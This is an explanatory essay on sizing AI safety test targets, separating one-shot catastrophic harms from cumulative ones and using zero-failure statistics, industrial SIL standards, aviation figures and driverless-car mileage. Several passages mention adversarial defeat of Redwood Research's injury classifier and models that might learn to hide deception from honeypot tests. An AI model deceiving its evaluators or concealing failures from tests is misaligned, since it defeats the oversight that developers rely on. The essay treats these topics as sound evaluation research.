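# Sorting AI harms into one-shot catastrophic and cumulative kinds to set evaluation targets

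## Two kinds of harm and the arithmetic of a safety target

Before releasing an AI system, a developer has to decide how often it may fail, and the acceptable rate depends on the kind of failure. Suppose an airline's chatbot misquotes the refund policy once in a hundred thousand conversations. The airline can find those cases, count them and pay the customers back. Now suppose a model gives a capable group the missing step in making a pathogen once in a billion conversations. That rate is ten thousand times lower, but the harm may be far worse because it can't be undone.

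The pathogen case is an example of *one-shot catastrophic harm*, which is severe damage that a single failure can cause and that nobody can feasibly repair. The refund case is an example of *cumulative harm*, which is damage that becomes serious only through many events or long exposure, each tolerable or correctable alone. The kind of harm affects the *target*, which is the highest failure rate, or total harm, that a developer or regulator accepts for a system to enter or remain in use. It also affects how many trials are needed to show that the system meets the target. The arithmetic mainly uses two quantities, failure rate and exposure. The *failure rate* is the probability of a harmful failure per use, per hour, per mile or per user (the unit matters, and people often leave it out). *Exposure* is the number of uses, hours, miles or users over which failures can occur.

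### Severity, reversibility and repetition

The definitions rest on three properties that people often confuse: how severe one event is, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the damage depends on repetition. A harm can have one of these properties without having all three. A fatal road crash is irreversible, yet governments count road deaths by the year and judge policy by the rate. A failed software update can stop a country's card payments for an afternoon, which is severe but reversible. One slanted answer to a voter's question has almost no effect, but the same slant in fifty million answers might matter a good deal, though no single answer would account for the harm.

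The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers listing a model's risks to consider several separate factors. As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises it, these include whether a risk has significant social or economic impact, whether it can materialise fast enough to outpace mitigations, and whether the damage is difficult or impossible to reverse. The standard industrial tool is less detailed. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), which a former ExxonMobil risk assessor wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as a risk matrix with probability on one axis and consequence on the other. Because the matrix has no axis for irreversibility, an assessor has to include it under "consequence", where it is easy to overlook.

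Severity also depends on who bears the loss. Deleting a small firm's only customer records may put the firm out of business without showing up in any national statistic. A target therefore has to specify whom it protects. Otherwise, two people can correctly classify the same event in different ways.

### How the distinction entered AI safety

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a simplifying assumption so that he could study how to give a machine-learning system a good objective without also having to solve the problem of rare, disastrous lapses. He assumed that "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and that only average behaviour over long periods matters. In this setting, developers keep collecting data and retraining, and the system's behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens. The formal version uses three quantities: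 ρ, a bound on the value that any one decision can lose; k, the latency, which is the number of decisions made before retraining catches up; and T, the total number of decisions. The goal is a total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, of at most some constant times ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision would shrink as use continues. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano could not prove such a bound for neural networks and argued only that something like it was reasonable to expect. Even in a low-stakes setting, a society could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans fail to understand.

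A year later, Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, took up the other half of the problem in a project that Christiano had proposed. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, defined their goal as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment. In their harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, a language model added one sentence to a story, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. Contractors hunted for injurious sentences that slipped through, and the team retrained the classifier on what they found. After retraining, contractors using a purpose-built tool needed 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. On 100,033 fresh samples, of which 2,447 were injurious, the four versions of the classifier missed two or three each. That difference is almost uninformative, because an observed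 count of two is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. Ziegler and colleagues conceded that measuring such reliable classifiers by random sampling is very expensive. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) reported that the project fell well short of its aim and that adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples. After publication, a team member needed about 40 minutes to build a grossly violent example to which the classifier gave a 0.10% probability of injury.

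### Four sorting questions

Evaluators should judge how much one event can destroy by the worst credible event, which may look nothing like the typical one. MIRI's author explains that in oil and gas, credible events include a reactor explosion but not a meteor strike on the plant. The same author estimates, very roughly, that well-run refineries routinely accept up to a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of one death from a single source. Nobody in the industry would accept the same odds of poisoning the nearby cities.

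A harm is repairable only if someone can feasibly undo the damage itself. Patching software prevents the next failure, but it does not restore a deleted file, recall leaked instructions or revive someone who has died. AI developers can overlook this because software is so easy to patch. Refunds and backups do count as repair, provided the refund arrives and the backup exists.

The harm from a repeated failure depends partly on how soon someone notices it. Reliability engineers separate evident failures, which operators discover in the normal course of work, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre that the driver discovers only when it is needed. A system with ten million uses a day and a failure rate of one in a million per use fails about ten times a day. An operator who notices within a day has about ten cases to put right, and one who notices after three months has about 900. Some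 building codes also set stricter limits for failures that come with little warning. *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, lists the failure probabilities that China's building standard permits as roughly 1 in 1,400 for a structure that gives way gradually and 1 in 9,300 for one in the same safety class that breaks suddenly.

A developer can also build delay into a deployment. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their hypothetical system is an AI research agent that works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, say 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They argue that this setup is low-stakes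 in Christiano's sense because it keeps ρk small. The stakes depend on the deployment setup as well as the model, so the same agent with an open internet connection would need a different argument.

Some harms simply add up. A thousand wrong refunds cost about a thousand times as much as one. Other harms interact, so a count of events understates the damage. For example, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes AI-driven disruptions that weaken institutions until a modest shock causes collapse.

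Some of the answers matter more than others. A harm is one-shot if a single event can destroy more than the people exposed to it could absorb and nobody can repair the loss, even if someone detects it promptly. For other harms, detection determines whether the harm stays correctable, and interaction between the events determines whether adding them up is a fair way to measure it.

### From a target to a failure rate

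Let p be the failure rate per use and N the number of uses. The expected number of failures is

Np.

This is the formula behind the warning in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) that even a very small failure rate can produce many failures over millions of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies it to language models, multiplying a measured failure probability by the expected number of queries. The result, and therefore which model is safer, depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Across 9,000 responses per model, GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time and Gemma practically never did, but Gemma failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, far more often than GPT-OSS. Over a million similar queries, GPT-OSS would give about 61,000 incoherent answers and Gemma would fail to refuse about 141,000 times.

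For a one-shot harm the expected count is the wrong thing to look at, since the first event already settles the matter. What counts is the chance of any event at all. One use passes without failure with probability 1 − p. If uses fail independently, all N pass with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p, this is very nearly 1 − e^(−Np). The chance of at least one failure is 63% when one failure is expected (Np = 1) and almost exactly 1% when Np = 0.01. The formula assumes that failures are independent, but shared flaws and determined adversaries both break that assumption.

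A popular chatbot might see roughly a billion uses (N = 10⁹) in a short time. Let p be the probability of harm per use. If the harm is one-shot and the developer will accept a 1% chance of it ever happening, then (1 − p)^N must be at least 0.99, which gives p ≈ 0.01/10⁹, or 10⁻¹¹. If the harm is cumulative and the developer will accept about 1,000 minor, correctable events, then Np = 1,000 and p = 10⁻⁶. The actual count would usually fall within about 60 of 1,000. The permitted rates differ by a factor of 100,000 for the same number of uses.

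### From a failure rate to a number of trials

A developer who wants to show that the failure rate is below p can run many trials and hope to see no failure. This is a zero-failure test, and its length follows from the same expression. If the true rate were p, the chance that n independent trials all came out clean would be (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence the developer needs that chance to be 5% or less:

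(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −2.996, so n must be at least about 2.996/p, or roughly 3/p. Statisticians use this result in reverse as the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The exact values barely differ from the approximation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 prompts without a failure for a rate of 1 in 100, then 2,995, 29,956 and 299,572 as the rate falls tenfold each time. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7/p trials, with no second failure, to support the same limit.

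Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) reminded surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death that a complication missing from a series can still happen. In drug safety, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule of three when a trial has found no cases of a given side effect. The same caution applies to AI evaluations. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would complete AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts, without a single harmful output 59.4% of the time.

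The billion-use system now has its test lengths:

| What the developer accepts over 1 billion uses | Permitted failure rate per use | Clean trials needed | Trials as a share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance of any event | 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 300 times as many |
| About 1,000 minor events | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 0.3% |

If δ is the tolerated chance of any event over a planned exposure of N, the permitted rate is about δ/N and the test needs about 3N/δ trials. At δ = 1%, that is 300 times the planned exposure, whatever the size of the product, so an exposure of a billion needs 3 × 10¹¹ trials. That number is more conceivable here than it would be for surgery, because computers can run trials in parallel. At a tenth of a cent each, the trials would cost $300 million. But a person or a reliable program would also have to grade every answer, and the test questions would have to resemble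 the real ones. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a feasible ceiling, and the test would need three million times that many.

The opposite mistake is to treat a 95% limit as a forecast, when it is a ceiling on what the evidence allows. After 300 clean trials the limit is 1%, and multiplying that by a billion uses gives ten million failures, a figure that nobody has any positive reason to believe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds, which analysts choose to be cautious, may backfire when used in later predictions and decisions. It recommends a Bayesian analysis that openly states what else is known about the rate and carries the whole range of uncertainty forward. For an AI failure that has never occurred, though, that other knowledge may be thin, and the answer then depends largely on the prior.

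### Measuring a rate that is common enough to see

Cumulative harms often allow a different kind of test, one that expects failures and counts them. If n independent samples have a true failure rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Setting that half-width equal to the desired margin E and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E².

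Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points (p = 0.001, E = 0.0002) requires a sample of about n = 96,000, which would contain about 96 failures. Hospital researchers routinely measure higher rates this way. In one Swedish study, which *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* reproduces as a model of good reporting, researchers expected preventable adverse events in about 5% of admissions and chose a sample of 2,000 admissions to measure that rate to within one percentage point.

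At the same failure rate, counting failures takes more trials than a zero-failure test. For a rate of 0.1%, about 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to support an upper limit, while measuring the rate takes 96,000. Evaluating a cumulative harm takes fewer trials than evaluating a one-shot harm because the rate involved is one in a thousand rather than one in a hundred billion. Deployment also helps, because 96,000 is only about one in ten thousand of a billion uses, so an operator can draw the sample from live traffic, change the system and draw another. For a one-shot harm, the first informative observation from live traffic would be the catastrophe.

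Comparing two versions of a model takes more care than measuring one. Kaur finds that an evaluator needs roughly 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate. None of the eight public test suites in the study contains that many.

The assumption evaluators most easily forget is that samples are independent. Test writers tend to produce prompts in families, from a template and its paraphrases, and a model that fails on one prompt is more likely to fail on others in the same family. With families of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, evaluators need about 182,000 samples to match 96,000 independent ones. Evaluators also need to report the right rate. Np requires the failure rate per response, because users receive responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to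 four of 328 prompts. The evaluators had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of harmful ones. From these figures, readers can estimate a failure rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%, but they can't calculate the rate per response.

A target of 10⁻¹¹ can still be meaningful. Aviation uses a comparable figure for catastrophic failures, a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that engineers treat it as a target for the safety argument, not a measurement. The paper holds that AI alignment researchers cannot yet calculate whether a system meets such a target, because they lack data on base rates, systems that stay the same over time, and a workable list of ways those systems can fail. Industrial engineers have these things to a greater degree, and they write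 required failure probabilities into standards as safety integrity levels.

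## How industrial safety standards set required failure rates

Many of these standards derive from IEC 61508, which grew out of a long debate about software and was first published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 1998. Before the 1980s, plants ran their emergency logic on electromechanical relays, whose behaviour engineers found easy to follow. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety specialists doubted that plants should rely on them in an emergency. Their objections included that software was hard to verify and that a fault could stay hidden for long periods until particular operating conditions triggered it (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*).

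IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable systems that detect a dangerous situation and act on it. Engineers apply it to one safety function at a time. In a chemical plant, for example, an ordinary control system keeps the pressure in a tank steady by adjusting an outlet valve. If that valve sticks shut, the pressure rises and the tank may explode. An emergency shutdown function guards against this with a pressure sensor, a controller and a second valve that cuts off the inflow. It stays idle until there is a *demand*, an occasion when it has to work to prevent harm.

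### Two tables for two patterns of use

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades, each with a range of permitted failure probabilities. If a safety function is needed no more than once a year, the standard limits its average probability of failure on demand (PFD). Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the home smoke alarm as an example of such a low-demand function, because its sensor works all day but rarely or never has to raise the alarm. For functions that are needed more often, or that keep equipment safe continuously during normal operation, the standard limits the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

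| Level | Probability of failure on demand (one demand a year or fewer) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent demands, or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The reason for the two units is practical. A shutdown valve that seized two years ago does no damage until someone needs it, so what matters is the chance of finding it seized. A railway signalling system is in use all the time, and a dangerous failure there can lead to an accident almost at once. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces the IEC's own explanation, expresses this through the hazard rate h, the rate at which the dangerous event happens despite the safeguard. For a low-demand function with d demands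 a year,

h = d × PFD.

For a high-demand or continuous function, the hazard rate is the rate of dangerous failures. The two columns give about the same hazard rate when a function has one demand a year. At that demand rate, a function with a PFD of 10⁻⁴ lets through 10⁻⁴ dangerous events a year, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour over the year's 8,760 hours.

Both columns sort functions by how often they have to act. Neither shows the consequences of failure, so taking SIL 4 to mean "catastrophic" and SIL 1 to mean "minor" is a misreading of the table.

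### From a tolerable accident rate to a permitted failure probability

A company or regulator considers severity earlier, when deciding how often an accident may happen. Lundteigen gives a five-point scale of consequences, whose top grade covers multiple deaths, the loss of an entire facility and almost irreparable damage to the environment. The next grade covers a single death and damage that people can repair within a certain time. The scale therefore combines the size of a loss and the possibility of repair, which are separate in the four sorting questions.

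Offshore oil and gas companies often tolerate the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the control room, no more than once in 10,000 years. They typically set a limit ten times stricter for any one event that could cause such a loss. Meeting the limit may not be enough, because British practice also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". If the risk is between the intolerable level and a level that everyone accepts, a company has to keep reducing it until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Lundteigen acknowledges that setting any such limit implies accepting some deaths.

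The rest is division. Suppose the plant's owners decide that the tank may explode at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, or once in 20,000 years. Suppose also that the ordinary control system lets the pressure get away once in ten years, which makes d = 0.1 a year. Then

PFD = h/d = (5 × 10⁻⁵)/0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴.

The shutdown function is allowed to fail once in 2,000 demands, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 3. If the control system were less reliable and lost control of the pressure once a year, the permitted probability of failure on demand (PFD) would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, or SIL 4, even though the explosion would be no worse. A disaster that would kill hundreds may require only SIL 1 if demands are rare. For example, if the tolerable rate is once in a million years and a demand occurs once in 20,000 years, the permitted PFD is 0.02.

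The next task is to find out how reliable the hardware has to be. Part 6 of the standard gives simplified formulas for this, which *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a workshop for safety engineers, covers. The simplest case has a single channel (one sensor, one controller, one valve) that suffers hidden dangerous failures at a constant rate λ and that technicians test every T hours. Right after a test, they know that the channel works. At a time t later, it has failed with probability 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small. A demand could arrive at any moment in the interval, so the engineer takes the average:

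PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

With a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and

λ = 2 × (5 × 10⁻⁴)/8,760 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

That is about one hidden failure in a thousand years of service. λ is the rate at which the channel breaks, so it can't be checked against the hourly column, which limits a rate equivalent to the rate of dangerous events. Doing so would place the function under SIL 2 and wrongly suggest that it falls short.

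With monthly tests, the channel could fail twelve times as often and still meet the target. Plant operators apply this by recording the failures that tests reveal, recalculating the PFD and testing more often if it has risen above the limit. Lundteigen cautions that more frequent tests only compensate for unreliable equipment and do not make it more reliable.

The formula also holds only if every test finds every hidden failure. Suppose the yearly test finds only 80% of them and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. The detectable 80% then contributes 0.8 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the PFD, and the other 20%, with an interval ten times as long, contributes 0.2 × 5 × 10⁻³. The total is 1.4 × 10⁻³, so the function drops from SIL 3 to SIL 2 with the same hardware.

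Engineers can also divide the required risk reduction among several layers of protection. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the owners meet the same 5 × 10⁻⁴ requirement by combining a shutdown function with a PFD of 10⁻² and a separate safety system that fails five times in a hundred. Another tank, with its existing safeguards, would suffer a dangerous overpressure about once in 833 years, while the limit is once in 10,000. Adding a function with a PFD of only 0.05 reduces the frequency to once in 16,667 years. An extra layer can therefore reduce risk substantially even if it is not very reliable, provided it fails independently of the others.

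IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, has several rules to stop designers from simply assuming that independence. The 2003 edition (IEC, 2003) requires them to consider, for example, whether the same material could plug both the relief valves and the sensors. They may not credit an ordinary control system with a tenfold or greater reduction in risk unless they build it to the safety standard. They should also avoid relying on a single SIL 4 function wherever practicable, because that level of performance is hard to achieve and maintain. If they calculate that they need SIL 4, they should consider making the process itself safer or adding another layer of protection.

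### Aviation's severity classes

Civil aviation bases its required failure rates more directly on harm. The US guidance for airliners, tabulated in *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, sorts failure conditions into severity classes and gives each class a range of probabilities per flight-hour.

| Severity class | Typical effects | Probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, discomfort for passengers | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |
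| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally the loss of the aircraft | Below 10⁻⁹ |

Industrial safety standards do base the required probability on the kind of harm, but even the figure for catastrophic failures depends on exposure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. They did not think the requirement unreasonable, because an aircraft has many systems that could each cause a catastrophe.

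The aviation figure implies a lifetime exposure of about 10⁸ flight-hours for the fleet. A popular chatbot can quickly exceed that many uses. If its developer allowed a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per use, a billion uses would bring a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. A rate of 10⁻⁹ is strict for airliners because of how much they fly, but it is not necessarily strict for a product with a different exposure.

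### Why testing cannot show such figures for software

A manufacturer can estimate λ for a valve from the failure records of thousands of similar valves. Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start, and it fails when an input reaches one of them. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to test a program with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average, and a single failure is too little data for a confident estimate.

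Very low hourly failure rates are hard to verify by testing, but the difficulty is much smaller for functions that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli's figures show the difference. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has at least 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour mission. If a program received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. The tank's shutdown function is closer to that case. By the rule for zero-failure tests, engineers need about 6,000 simulated demands without a failure to support a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is feasible if the simulations are realistic. To support a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper end of SIL 4 for continuous use, they would need 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years.

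Fixing bugs until a program meets the required failure rate can take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the removal of one bug to 0.0008 after the removal of six. For a program with ten inputs a second, the requirement is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted trend, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one study of large systems that they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

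Redundancy works well for hardware, but it is harder to rely on for software because separately written versions of a program may fail together. Suppose three teams each write a version, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could lie anywhere between zero and about 10⁻². In the experiment that Butler and Finelli describe as the most famous on this question, Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would have if failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this is partly because some inputs are hard for everybody, so if one team makes a mistake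 on an input, another team is more likely to make one too. To show that shared failures are rare enough, engineers would have to run the same impossibly long test.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask how much confidence a long run without failure should give an observer. For an observer who starts with no information about the program and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of it surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The odds of it surviving another t₀ hours are therefore even, so an observer who wants even odds of surviving a billion hours has to watch a billion hours first. Strong prior confidence would shorten the wait, and the usual basis for it is a good development method. But if n out of n earlier projects with the same method succeeded, an observer with no other information should give the next one a chance of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a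 one-in-twelve chance that the next project falls short.

Reviewing their 1993 paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers now let engineers simulate very extensive tests. They argued that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks each answer does so correctly. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. In their view, the limit varies by system and changes as evidence accumulates. AI developers can run trials in parallel on a scale that nobody could in 1993, so the number of trials is often a smaller problem for them than making the trials realistic and grading the answers correctly.

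### What engineers use in place of a measurement

The avionics software standard does not include probabilities of software errors, because the body that wrote it examined methods for estimating them and concluded that none gave results it could trust. Airlines and regulators rely instead on prescribed design and verification practices. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that regulators require a very low failure probability, cannot prove that it has been met, and so adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification".

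IEC 61508 pairs its numerical targets with working practices that become stricter as the SIL rises. At SIL 3 and 4, the standard highly recommends that developers run systematic checks on the error-prone parts of a programming language, but it makes no such recommendation at SIL 1 and 2. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also highly recommends statistical testing to validate SIL 4 software, although another part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. A note in the process-industry standard states that engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure, such as design mistakes, only qualitatively. A SIL on a certificate therefore combines a calculation about hardware with a judgement about how carefully people worked.

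It remains unclear how much that judgement is worth. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that the engineers who depend on IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following a level's recommended practices proves about the finished system. They found little hard evidence that the practices work, partly because nobody was collecting it. Some engineers they respected wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults because they thought such numbers invite self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, arguing that without probabilities nobody can settle which practices give better assurance. They thought an honest calculation is useful to a regulator even when it leaves little confidence in a system before it enters service.

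Britain's nuclear regulator instead limited what designers could claim. Its 1991 draft guidance did not let them claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, however well they had built it. This may be the most useful precedent in the field for a frontier AI developer, because it limits claims to what evidence can support and requires designers to achieve any further safety through separate safeguards.

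### Applying the method to AI

Lundteigen reads the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, as not permitting engineers to use AI inside a safety function, for instance to decide when to shut a tank's inlet valve. Developers specify a trained model through its data, so there is no explicit specification to check it against, and nobody can review its code line by line. The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization published a technical report in 2024 on possible ways to address these problems and are turning it into a standard. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, also finds a gap between how developers build AI and what conventional standards recommend, and concludes that developers will need other kinds of safety argument to fill it.

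The other question is whether the method can set limits on AI when the AI is itself the hazard. The former ExxonMobil risk assessor writing for MIRI thinks that developers should at least follow the usual steps of probabilistic risk assessment. They would estimate the likelihood and consequences of a disaster if nothing were done, list the measures they propose, and state the residual risk that would remain with those measures in place. The author knew of no major AI developer that had published such an estimate. For comparison, the author cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who decided during the Manhattan Project to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was higher than three in a million. The median AI expert in a 2023 survey put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, which is more than ten thousand times Compton's limit.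 The author argues that an estimate like that would stop work at once in a mature industry.

The comparison works as a statement about risk tolerance, but it also shows how weak the numbers are. Compton's colleagues understood the relevant physics and could do the calculation. The survey figure is a collection of opinions about an entire field over an unspecified period, as the author partly concedes, and an engineer could not divide it by a demand rate to get a requirement for a safeguard. The essay's estimates of what various measures would achieve, such as one or two factors of ten for an international ban on superintelligence, are also very rough, as the author acknowledges.

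*Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk* collects numerical limits from civil engineering, aviation, nuclear power and other fields to show how far AI is from ordinary practice. But its author does not want regulators to demand such numbers from AI companies, fearing they would get "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments", and prefers abundant caution to well-calibrated estimates of catastrophe. The history of software certification gives that worry some support, since a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ has been required for decades even though no one has been able to demonstrate it.

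A more basic obstacle is that AI researchers lack base rates, stable systems and a workable list of failure modes. Engineers assessing the tank have all three. They take the frequency of a stuck valve from company records or data handbooks. They can expect next year's valve to behave like this year's, and if someone changes a component or a setting, a formal review may send them back to the original hazard analysis. To list possible failures, they hold a workshop and combine each physical quantity (flow, pressure, temperature, level) with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". "More pressure" leads them to the stuck outlet valve. The method can miss failures, but there are few enough quantities for the group to work through them all. Nobody has a comparable list for a model that answers free text on any subject, and developers may replace the model within months.

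Periodic testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency, which is true of a valve but may not be true of an AI model. AI developers run honeypot tests, simulated situations that give a model an opportunity and an incentive to deceive its trainers. A MIRI author warns that training a model to pass these tests may also train it to conceal its deception, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. The tests then find a smaller share of failures than the λT/2 formula assumes, and the rest accumulate for as long as the system stays in use. Simpler failures can also stay hidden, as when one of Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons went missing without anyone noticing.

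Even so, the hazard-rate formula is useful for a safeguard placed around a model. The billion-use system in the previous section needed a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻¹¹ per use, which would take 3 × 10¹¹ trials without a failure to support. But most uses are harmless and don't require the safeguard to act. If one use in a million is a real attempt at catastrophic misuse, a safeguard that fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per attempt meets the same target. Testers need about 300,000 attempts without a failure to support that rate, which is still a lot of work but a million times less. The developer also has to defend the one-in-a-million figure, because the safety argument now depends on it and an attacker can raise it by trying again.

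A safeguard's failure rate can depend heavily on where the demands come from, as Redwood Research's injury classifier shows. On injurious samples that arose at random, the classifier failed about once in a thousand demands, which is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in the low-demand column. Contractors who set out to defeat it needed less than half an hour. The industrial formulas cover demands caused by events such as a stuck outlet valve, and have no term for an opponent who searches for weak points in the shutdown system.

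## Driverless cars and deaths that can be counted

Road traffic has few such opponents, and crashes are frequent enough to measure a death rate. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A fatal crash is irreversible for the victim, but road deaths are a cumulative harm for the country. One crash rarely kills more than a few people, a crash in Phoenix does not make one in Atlanta more likely, and the yearly total is the death rate per mile times the miles driven. A government can therefore set a target rate, measure the actual rate, and compare human drivers with driverless cars. However, the target applies to the population as a whole, and meeting it does not help the people who are still hit.

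### How many miles would be enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they match the human record. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, the zero-failure formula gives, for 95% confidence,

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

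The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if no one dies. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would have only about a 9% chance of driving that far without a death. To show an improvement of that size, testers have to expect deaths and count them, which takes much longer.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
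|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If H is the human rate and A the improvement, the mileage needed to show the improvement is

n = (1 − A)(1.645 + 0.842)² / (A²H),

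where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and cars that were 20% safer about 99. Chance alone typically moves a count of 99 by about 10 (its square root), so a gap of 25 is just wide enough to stand out. Because A is squared, small improvements are very expensive to demonstrate. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the test fleet.

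Larger safety improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate. The formula is unreliable for very small numbers of deaths, but by an exact Poisson calculation, cars that cut deaths by 80% would need to drive about 580 million miles with no more than two deaths. That would still take 100 cars 26 years, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

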